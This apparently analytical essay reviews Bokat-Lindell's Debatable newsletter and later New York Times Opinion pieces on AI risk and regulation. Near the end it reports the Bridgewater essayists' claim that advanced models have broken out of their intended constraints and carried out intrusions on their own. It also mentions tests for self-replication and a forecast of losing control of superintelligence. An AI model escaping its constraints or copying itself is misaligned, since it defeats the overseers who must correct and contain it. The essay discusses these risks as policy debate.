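# Spencer Bokat-Lindell, the Debatable newsletter and the AI risk debate in New York Times Opinion

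## What was Debatable, and how did it set out a dispute?

Debatable was a newsletter from the opinion section of The New York Times, which is separate from the paper's news reporting. Spencer Bokat-Lindell, a staff editor in that section, wrote it from 2019 to February 2023. A typical issue covered one current dispute, such as whether the United States should rely more on nuclear power, and set out the competing positions, mostly by quoting people who had already argued for them elsewhere. The newsletter closed shortly before the spring of 2023, when whether AI could cause human extinction became a leading public debate.

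In *A farewell to readers*, the last issue, Bokat-Lindell (2023) described Debatable's aim as providing "an entry point" into disagreements that were pressing but seemed impenetrable. Some readers had said it helped them get past the noise of instant opinion and figure out where they stood, or reconsider it. This aim is more demanding than keeping people informed, because an issue also had to help readers decide what they thought themselves.

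Debatable's farewell email went out on Wednesday, February 22, 2023. In a note above it, The New York Times pointed subscribers to Opinion Today, a newsletter published Monday through Saturday. Most old issues would remain on the Times's website, and Bokat-Lindell would stay at Times Opinion to work on other projects.

Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic daily with an English edition, republished some of the writing under license from the Times. Of fourteen pieces by Bokat-Lindell that it carried, twelve have a question in the title, such as "Is a Recession the Only Way to Stop Inflation?" and "Will the Ukraine War Spell the End of Globalization?" The two exceptions, both among the earlier pieces it carried, are about the 2020 vice-presidential debate and the coming Covid winter. A question doesn't commit the author to a side, but it does determine what counts as an answer, as Debatable's issue on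 nuclear power shows.

### The nuclear power issue

When friends and other journalists heard that another climate issue of Debatable was in the works, they would ask what was left to debate, given the scientific consensus. "Quite a lot, as it turned out," Bokat-Lindell wrote. The questions concerned how to respond to warming, not whether it was happening: whether the United States could get to zero emissions by 2050, what it owed the rest of the world, and whether a carbon tax would be enough or the country needed something like the Green New Deal.

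Bokat-Lindell opens *Is there a Nuclear Option for Stopping Climate Change?*, from August 2021, by rejecting, for electricity, the familiar story that countries kept burning fossil fuels because the alternatives weren't ready until recently. Nuclear power dates from the 1950s, emits no carbon dioxide and has caused far fewer deaths than coal, oil and gas. At the time, nuclear power and renewables each supplied 20 percent of American electricity, and fossil fuels supplied the other 60 percent. The Biden administration wanted a carbon-free grid by 2035, and Bokat-Lindell asks whether nuclear power should play a bigger role in getting there.

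Before quoting anyone, Bokat-Lindell narrows the dispute to one country and one part of its energy use, and presents as background two of the best facts for nuclear power (no carbon, few deaths) that its supporters might otherwise have had to argue for. But "a bigger role" allows answers between yes and no, and Bokat-Lindell ends up making use of them.

Three headed sections follow. "The case for going nuclear" begins with France, which expanded its nuclear industry in the 1970s to escape its dependence on foreign oil and then cut emissions faster than any country has since, while its economy grew. Robinson Meyer of The Atlantic applies the example to the United States. Solar and wind farms, the section continues, take up more land than nuclear plants and depend on the weather. Several studies found that utilities could reach 80 percent carbon-free electricity by 2030 with existing renewable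 technology, but that the last 20 percent would be harder, and Times reporter Brad Plumer notes that batteries and hydrogen can't yet fill the gap. On safety, Bokat-Lindell cites a 2019 Times article by Joshua Goldstein, Staffan Qvist and Steven Pinker, who wrote that in sixty years of nuclear power, three accidents had raised public alarm and only Chernobyl had directly killed anyone. He compares this with a study that attributed 8.7 million deaths in 2018 alone to air pollution from fossil fuels. To deal with radioactive waste, the same three writers propose recycling more than 90 percent of the spent fuel and burying the rest deep underground, as Finland does.

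The opposing part has a mild title, "Why nuclear power isn't a silver bullet." It begins by conceding that nuclear power may well be safer than the public believes, but replies that in a democracy the public's beliefs matter. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan closed nearly all its plants and its emissions rose. The next objection is that nuclear plants cost billions of dollars to build, and their costs have kept climbing while solar power has become so cheap that a new solar project can compete with an existing nuclear plant. Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian, says no country has built a safe and competitive nuclear industry in a market-based economy, which would make France a poor model.

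Bokat-Lindell then returns to the supporters, who say that a price on carbon or better reactor designs could fix the economics. The Department of Energy had agreed to fund two such designs. Critics reply that carbon taxes had made no political progress, and the Union of Concerned Scientists found no obvious improvement in the advanced designs, which could take decades to become commercially viable. He introduces the last objection, that reactors take too long to build, as "perhaps most important." Most American reactors since 1979 have taken over ten years to build, and Allison Macfarlane writes in Foreign Affairs that the country has run out of time.

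"The case for keeping our options open" is about half as long as either of the others, and it shifts the question to whether existing plants should keep running. A big nuclear revival looked unlikely anyway, with five reactors due to retire that year and only two under construction, both of them years late and billions over budget. Leah Stokes, a climate policy expert at the University of California, Santa Barbara, says that where countries have phased out nuclear power, fossil fuels have tended to replace it. By one estimate, a carbon-free American grid would cost about half a trillion dollars more without nuclear power.

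Bokat-Lindell never explicitly reaches a verdict on nuclear power. The closing lines belong to David Roberts, an energy and climate journalist, who thinks it absurd to be for or against nuclear power as a matter of identity. Roberts says to build whatever carbon-free options are "fastest and (with all costs considered) cheapest," and adds that nuclear power "doesn't currently fit that bill," though new designs might change that. In effect, he answers the opening question with a no for now, at least for new plants. Because his answer comes last, under a heading that sounds reasonable to almost everybody, a reader could easily take it for Bokat-Lindell's own view, which it may be.

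The positions in the newsletter range from expanding nuclear power, to doubting that it can do much, to keeping the existing plants. No one argues for shutting them down, which is presented only as something that would make a hard job harder. Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren had both proposed phasing out nuclear power along with fossil fuels, but the newsletter gives this one sentence and follows it immediately with the half-trillion-dollar estimate.

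Still, the arrangement can show a reader that both sides have their facts right but count different things, which a single opinion article would probably hide. Goldstein, Qvist and Pinker describe Fukushima as an accident that directly killed nobody. The critics' part also reports no direct deaths, but it adds 164,000 people displaced, thousands of deaths related to the evacuation and a cleanup bill of some $200 billion. On safety, the supporters compare nuclear power with coal, oil and gas, while the critics compare it with solar and wind. The right comparison depends on what a given plant would replace. If Stokes is correct, closing an old reactor mostly means burning more fossil fuel, so the supporters' comparison fits existing plants. A new reactor competes for money with new solar farms, so the critics' comparison fits there. Bokat-Lindell doesn't spell this out, but the newsletter includes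 the facts a reader needs to work it out.

### What the survey left out

Amory Lovins, a longtime advocate of energy efficiency, thought the question was badly framed. In his reply, which he adapted for CounterPunch's *Low Carbon Misses the Point* (2021), he complains that debates of this kind look at carbon and barely mention cost or speed. He says new wind and solar power cost 3 to 8 times less than new nuclear power on the bank Lazard's figures, and 5 to 13 times less on Bloomberg's, so a dollar spent on reactors displaces much less fossil fuel than one spent on wind or solar. He also says such debates ignore energy demand, citing the International Energy Agency's finding that energy savings produced three quarters of the world's decarbonization between 2010 and 2016.

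Lovins's complaint about cost and speed is a bit unfair to this issue of the newsletter, where both make up much of the critics' case. But Bokat-Lindell does treat them as separate drawbacks and never combines them into carbon saved per dollar or per year, the comparison Lovins wants. Lovins is right about efficiency, because the issue never mentions the possibility of using less electricity.

Two of Lovins's smaller points probably weaken the issue more. Bokat-Lindell states as plain fact that solar farms need much more land than nuclear plants. Lovins considers this a myth, because solar needs about the same amount of land or somewhat less once the nuclear fuel cycle is counted. He also says people commonly mischaracterize what happened in Germany and Japan, two of the three countries that the issue names as places where fossil fuels filled the gap. The case for keeping old reactors relies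 on those examples. Lovins is a partisan and cites his own papers, so his objections don't settle who is right, but a reader of the issue wouldn't have known that these points were disputed. A survey of a debate shows the disagreements its author has noticed, and whatever the author states between the quotations looks undisputed.

To Bokat-Lindell's credit, the author seems to have expected this. According to CounterPunch, the article asked readers to write in with any point of view it had missed. Readers sometimes corrected the newsletter on other subjects. In a 2019 Thanksgiving issue, a Times food reporter dismissed turducken as "performative" cooking. The philosopher Judith Butler, who made that word famous, emailed to clarify one of its meanings. Bokat-Lindell called this perhaps the best reader response the newsletter ever got.

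### Disputes without two sides

Bokat-Lindell organized *How Worried Should You Be About Monkeypox?* by how much anyone knew, rather than as a case for and a case against. It was written around the start of June 2022, when confirmed cases had just passed 600 across 26 countries. One part covers what scientists thought they knew, including that the strain in circulation had killed roughly 1 to 3.6 percent of patients in past outbreaks, mostly in poor rural areas, and that smallpox vaccines could prevent the disease if people got them within four days of infection. Another covers what nobody knew yet, including why the virus was suddenly spreading worldwide. It had picked up some 47 genetic changes since about 2018, though scientists would expect one or two a year, and the virologist Trevor Bedford called it "unclear" whether any of them helped it pass between people. The final part covers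 what health officials should do.

The newsletter never directly answers the question in its title. It gives a rough sense of the balance of opinion, in phrases like "broadly optimistic" (about stopping the outbreak) and "not everyone is confident." That seems about right for a fast-moving outbreak. A for-and-against format would have been worse, since it would have required inventing one camp that was worried and another that wasn't.

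The one direct disagreement between experts, over whether monkeypox could linger in the air, shows how little a survey can help a reader choose between them. Luis Sigal, an expert in poxviruses, said that the virus is larger and heavier than the coronavirus and so wouldn't travel as far. Linsey Marr, an expert in airborne transmission, disputed this on Twitter. Debatable gives Sigal's reason but not Marr's, though her specialty is arguably closer to the question. A reader could call it a draw because there is one expert on each side, or side with Sigal because he gave an argument, but neither would be a good way to decide.

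The issue on nuclear power gives readers even less help in judging the weight of expert opinion. Bokat-Lindell identifies Stokes as a climate policy expert and Oreskes as a historian, but gives no credentials for Macfarlane, or for Goldstein, Qvist and Pinker, beyond where their articles appeared. He reports that "many climate experts" want to keep existing plants open, but he doesn't say how many. He quotes one of them, plus a journalist who agrees that a hard stance makes no sense. The claim may be true, but readers have to take it on trust.

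Forecasts raise a similar problem. Bokat-Lindell's *How Will the Ukraine War End?*, from March 2022, sets out four possible futures instead of opposing sides: a quick peace deal, a long war, deeper Chinese involvement, and a Russian victory that leads to further invasions. It reports that Western officials thought an early deal unlikely and that the retired admiral James Stavridis considered partition the most probable outcome. But it doesn't rank the four futures against each other, and they aren't exclusive (China could get more involved in a long war). Readers get a list of things to watch for, but little help in deciding which to expect.

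### How neutral was it meant to be?

Bokat-Lindell didn't claim to have no views, and stated them most clearly in the farewell issue's passage on "cancel culture," the complaint that people who voice unpopular opinions now face public shaming or lose their jobs. Bokat-Lindell wrote that people across the political spectrum earnestly felt this worry before the right seized on it as part of a broader campaign against "wokeness," aimed increasingly at what children learn about race and gender. Bokat-Lindell reported having tried to "speak plainly about the partisan political origins of this campaign" while giving the underlying debates "a fair airing."

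Bokat-Lindell felt free to judge who was pushing a dispute and why, while the arguments themselves were supposed to get a hearing whoever was pushing them. This distinction is defensible, and more candid than pretending to have no view, but supporters of the campaign would presumably reject the account of its origins and might well doubt that a fair airing could follow it. Bokat-Lindell goes on to say that the stakes had proved "very material," and points to the growing push to ban books with Black or L.G.B.T.Q. authors or subjects and to limit transgender people's rights.

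The issue on nuclear power is also plainspoken in places, though its subject is less heated. Bokat-Lindell writes, without citing a source, that renewables "pose no comparable safety risk," one paragraph after granting that nuclear power may be safer than the public thinks. Both are judgments, one against nuclear power and one in its favor. He withholds a policy conclusion, but his choice of who speaks last nudges the reader toward one.

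## Did Debatable cover AI risk, and what did Times Opinion publish after it closed?

A limited search found no issue of Debatable on AI risk and no later signed work on AI by Bokat-Lindell. The search did not include the Times's own archive, which holds most of the old issues, so one on AI risk could still exist.

The best clue is the farewell issue, in which Bokat-Lindell picked out past issues that might stay useful for months or years. He grouped them under nine subjects: climate change, the state of democracy, Ukraine, pandemics, relations between the United States and China, population growth, feminism, cancel culture and Thanksgiving food. An issue on AI would have been a natural choice for such a list in February 2023, so its absence is evidence that Debatable never ran one, though weak evidence because the list was a selection.

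None of the fourteen pieces that Asharq Al-Awsat republished is about AI, but they are limited evidence that Debatable never covered it. The latest of Bokat-Lindell's pieces there, on whether the war in Ukraine had an end in sight, dates from nearly six months into the invasion, or about August 2022. ChatGPT became widely available on November 30 of that year (Morozov, Eno and colleagues, 2024, *The AI We Deserve*), exactly twelve weeks before Debatable's last issue. If Bokat-Lindell wrote about chatbots at all, he most likely did so in those twelve weeks, which the republished pieces don't cover. A week before the farewell issue, the newsletter was about the Chinese spy balloon.

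### The spring after the farewell

On March 29, 2023, five weeks after Debatable closed, the Times reported on an open letter in which Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others called for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI. On May 30, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement whose signatories asked the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and academics signed it, according to *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

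Debatable had already discussed both of the dangers in that comparison. In the farewell issue, Bokat-Lindell wrote that the invasion of Ukraine had put nuclear war back in people's minds, and he passed on a warning from the Times columnist Zeynep Tufekci that a much deadlier pandemic could be close. The newsletter doesn't seem to have covered AI as a potential catastrophe before it closed.

Times Opinion turned to AI risk soon after Debatable closed. The New York Times' *Why A.I. Might Not Take Your Job or Supercharge the Economy* (2023), an episode of Opinion columnist Ezra Klein's podcast, dates from April 7, about six weeks after Debatable's last issue. Klein had asked listeners for questions that spring. Usually no one topic dominates, but this time most of them asked about AI, including whether it posed an existential threat and whether robots would take their jobs.

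The extinction statement was short because its signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, told the Times that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. Some critics were suspicious of a warning from the people building the technology, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who both signed. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract everyone from what they were already doing, such as taking people's data and using huge amounts of energy.

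Columbia Journalism Review, which reported Bender's remark, also interviewed John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The interviewer, Mike Laws, pointed out that Manhattan Project veterans had founded the Bulletin, so people had warned about their own invention before. The comparison shows that such a warning can be sincere, but the Bulletin's founders weren't running companies that competed to sell the technology they warned about. Mecklin thought the AI warnings would be useful if they got governments to take the dangers seriously and begin regulating.

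### Who was warning, and why

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, and Nathan Sanders based their account of the dispute on this suspicion about motives. Their guest essay first ran in the Times, and Schneier reposted it in October 2023 as *AI Risks* on the site Schneier on Security.

Schneier and Sanders start by arguing that you can work out what people in the AI debate want from who is speaking and which words they choose. One camp talks about safety, another about ethics or integrity, and others about security or economics. Schneier and Sanders use these differences to identify three factions.

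The "doomsayers" fear that a superintelligent AI could kill or enslave everyone. Schneier and Sanders include in this group Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, and rich backers drawn to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. The "reformers" care about harm that is already happening, such as police and courts treating people of color unfairly, hiring software marking down résumés with feminine wording, and low-paid contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for OpenAI. The "warriors" worry about terrorists with powerful tools or about China winning an AI race. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that some warriors are sincere and say others are after money.

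Schneier and Sanders side openly with the reformers. Their main argument against the doomsayers is that extinction is hypothetical and far off, while the other harms are here and well documented, so lawmakers who concentrate on extinction may neglect the other harms. They also cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects any existential danger to arrive gradually enough for people to see it and change course. They note that many of the researchers giving the warnings are still building AI at full speed, which they take to mean that a pause is unrealistic.

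Schneier and Sanders argue that the factions are really fighting over who gets to hold power. So they want governments to strengthen the rules already known to limit corporate power, make companies disclose more while they develop AI, and fund a public AI project to compete with the private ones.

Debatable set out disputes very differently. Bokat-Lindell's nuclear issue sorted arguments under headings that a supporter of nuclear power could have accepted, while Schneier and Sanders sort people. Hardly anyone who fears extinction from AI would call themselves a "doomsayer," but most people would be glad to be called a "reformer." Sorting people does show who stands to gain, which Debatable's format tended to hide. But someone who profits from talk of extinction, as Altman might, could still be right about the danger.

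A reader who signed as Medo made the best reply in the comments on Schneier on Security, within an hour and a half of the essay going up there. Medo wrote that AI risk used to be a longtermist concern because dangerous AI seemed a long way off. But progress had been so fast that many people now expected human-level AI within ten years, and they didn't need a theory about the far future to be worried. Schneier and Sanders had complained that a dogmatic longtermist would sacrifice people's well-being today to prevent a prophesied extinction. Medo answered that countries also make sacrifices now to avoid a possible catastrophe later when they give up fossil fuels. How much to give up is a fair question, and the answer depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Medo also asked what Elon Musk's ideas about who should have children or vote, which the essay brings up, had to do with AI risk.

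Medo was right about Musk, and the point about timing is the strongest objection to the essay. If the danger is near, the contrast between far-off fears and present harms no longer holds, and much of the case for putting the reformers first fails. The essay's sensible observation that a society can deal with more than one problem at a time still stands.

By 2025, Times Opinion was publishing much shorter timelines than Medo's. That May, the columnist Ross Douthat wrote a piece for Opinion Today, the newsletter the Times had suggested to Debatable's subscribers. *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (Douthat, 2025) introduced an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who co-wrote a forecast called "AI 2027." Kokotajlo and his collaborators envisioned an "intelligence explosion" within about two years, ending in a superintelligence that people had either tamed or lost control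 of. Douthat gave three reasons to take this forecast seriously, whereas Debatable would probably have presented several people who disagreed about it.

Brooks's point about gradual change has held up somewhat better. Another commenter on Schneier's site, Matt, argued that the doomsayers had always assumed a sudden leap by a single winner, but that AI was advancing slowly among many competitors. Gradual progress does allow more warning, but a warning only helps if somebody can slow down, and many people inside the companies were saying that they couldn't.

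### Why engineers asked for rules

Klein reported in his April 2023 column, *The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You*, that people in the AI industry were desperate for regulation, especially if it slowed them down.

The reasoning is that competition was forcing the companies to move too fast and cut corners. Any company that slowed to a safe pace would risk becoming irrelevant as its rivals carried on, so even one whose staff would all prefer to go slower keeps going. A government can change this by slowing every company at once. Schneier and Sanders treat the fact that worried researchers keep building AI as evidence that a pause is unrealistic. If this reasoning is right, that fact is better evidence that a voluntary pause is unrealistic than that a government-imposed one is.

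Klein then set out the kinds of rule he would put first:

- **Interpretability**, meaning the ability to understand why an AI system produces the answers it does. Klein wasn't sure that this was achievable. Without it, though, society would be handing more and more decisions to algorithms that nobody understands.
- **Security.** The easiest way for China, or for a group of hackers, to catch up would be to steal an American company's work. Klein thought it ridiculous to block exports of advanced chips to China and then simply hope that every 26-year-old engineer at OpenAI was being careful.
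- **Evaluations and audits.** Tests should look for anything from bias to skill at scams to a tendency for a model to copy itself across the internet. At the time, testing was voluntary and inconsistent, and outsiders could see little of it.

He also wanted AI companies to bear at least some liability for what their models do. He told regulators not to fear imperfect rules that slowed a young industry, since much of that industry was asking to be slowed down.

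The list is more useful than the extinction statement, which asked for no particular policy. It also has something for each of the three camps that Schneier and Sanders described a few months later, so people who disagree about which danger matters most could still agree on much of it. The reformers would welcome audits for bias, the warriors would welcome protection against theft, and checking whether a model can replicate itself comes about as close as a test can to what the doomsayers fear.

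Schneier and Sanders questioned the industry's request for regulation. They wrote that Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were calling for rules that would be expensive to follow, which would suit dominant companies and hold back start-ups. They also noted that big American companies had pleaded with European lawmakers to exempt their general-purpose AI from the strictest requirements. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was blunter in a guest essay for the Times two and a half years after Klein's column. She wrote that the industry often says the right thing about wanting rules "while actively working behind the scenes to scuttle major safeguards."

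These two replies don't fit together well. If strict rules protect the big companies, those companies should welcome them, but Klobuchar describes them fighting even mild ones. Her reply is more damaging to Klein, but it doesn't refute him. He was reporting what people in the industry told him, and a company's lobbyists may want something different from what its engineers want. A company can also sincerely want a rule that binds all its rivals while opposing every rule that might bind it first. Klobuchar's evidence does undermine the hope that the industry would help get such rules passed.

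### Who should write them

The New York Times published Klobuchar's essay, *State A.I. Laws Keep Us Safe. Trump's Next Move Could Upend That*, on December 9, 2025. The day before, President Trump had announced a coming executive order to replace state AI laws with a single set of national rules. "There must be only one rulebook," he wrote, as Broadband Breakfast's *Trump's AI Executive Order Triggers Concern* (2025) reported.

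Klobuchar begins with harms that people already know: stolen voices and likenesses, scams aimed at the elderly, fake political videos, and children who killed themselves after turning to chatbots for help. Congress had done little about them. She considered the most serious federal protection to be a law she had led with the Republican senator Ted Cruz, which lets people get intimate images, including AI fakes, removed if they were published without consent. States had gone further. Tennessee gave artists control over AI copies of their voices, Utah made some companies tell people when they were dealing with an AI, and 28 states had laws against deceptive political deepfakes. She argues that canceling the state laws before Congress passes strong standards would leave people with almost no protection.

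She also uses the extinction statement to criticize the industry, writing that tech leaders who had once called the risk of extinction a global priority were now at best divided and at worst lobbying against safeguards that threatened their short-term interests. She asks how a handful of state laws can be too much for them if they really are close to building superintelligence.

The opposing case is stronger than that last question suggests. The American Spectator's *AI is Facing Death by 50 State Regulatory Cuts* argues that differing state laws favor the biggest tech companies over their small competitors and endanger America's lead in AI. Klobuchar's jibe works against a giant with a large legal department, but it doesn't answer a start-up that has to keep track of fifty legislatures. Klein's argument also lends the opposing case some support, since a nationwide race among companies seems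 to call for national rules.

But Klobuchar also wants national standards. Once Congress had passed real ones, she would let it decide whether to override the states or let them go further. The conservative magazine's writer wants Congress to set standards too, and admits that it had so far failed to do so. They disagree about whether those standards should come before state laws are overridden. Klobuchar, who says they should, has the stronger position, because companies have less reason to help Congress write new laws if the states lose theirs first.

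The dispute did not follow party lines either. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that summer against a ban on state AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors had written a letter opposing the ban, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), and the coming order put at risk laws in states including Utah and Texas.

Trump signed the executive order on December 11, two days after Klobuchar's essay appeared. It allows the administration to sue states over their AI laws. *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, from the Center for American Progress, called the order legally unjustifiable and said it broke the administration's promises to spare state laws on child safety and data centers.

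### Two investors ask for a tax

The Times's guest essayists on AI in August 2026 included Greg Jensen and Nir Bar Dea, the managing chief investment officer and the chief executive of the asset manager Bridgewater Associates, who both stood to make a great deal of money from AI. The Salt Lake Tribune republished their essay under license as *This is one of the most important policy decisions of our lifetime*. They say that Bridgewater has invested in AI for years and would pay more than most under their proposals.

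Jensen and Bar Dea want policy to help society withstand the disruption and to prevent a technological catastrophe. They cite an internal Bridgewater analysis suggesting that AI could displace 18 percent of current American jobs within five years. In their view, governments encourage companies to replace people by taxing human labor but not machine labor. They therefore propose taxing tokens, the small units of data that an AI model reads and generates, and for which companies typically pay. The revenue could lower income taxes and help buy shares in the leading AI companies, which the government would distribute equally to all citizens.

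Jensen and Bar Dea don't show how Bridgewater arrived at its 18 percent, and economists were still arguing about what AI was doing to employment. David Leonhardt, an editorial director at Times Opinion, hosted three of them for The New York Times' *What if Labor Becomes Unnecessary?*, a conversation about whether and how AI was already affecting jobs. The tax is also a rather blunt way to protect work, because it would fall on a nurse's AI assistant as well as on software that replaced the nurse. Jensen and Bar Dea concede that the details need working out, including how to compare tokens across models and what to do about companies that replace American workers with models run abroad, but they don't think any of this is a reason to wait.

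Their second aim reflects the concerns of the people Schneier and Sanders had called doomsayers. The most advanced models, they write, have already broken out of their intended constraints and carried out sophisticated intrusions on their own. Most proposals of the time dealt with a model's public release. Jensen and Bar Dea think this is too late, because a model can do serious damage before then, so they also want strict safety standards for development. They want monitoring to continue after release, since people can extend or repurpose a system in ways its developer never foresaw. They warn that reducing the risks will be nearly impossible once models can improve themselves and act autonomously.

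The essay's authors are hard to sort by motive. They are financiers who worry about both jobs and catastrophe, and they ask for rules that they expect to hurt their own business. A cynic could say that investors also do badly in revolutions, and the essay does warn of a backlash like those that followed industrialization. A better objection is that the two halves of the plan may conflict. Citizens who own shares in AI companies would gain if those companies grew, and might be less willing to let a regulator slow them down.

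Jensen and Bar Dea concede that regulating AI so early and so aggressively may sound unrealistic and could unsettle stock markets, but they think it is more dangerous to wait until AI has done more damage to society or caused a catastrophe.
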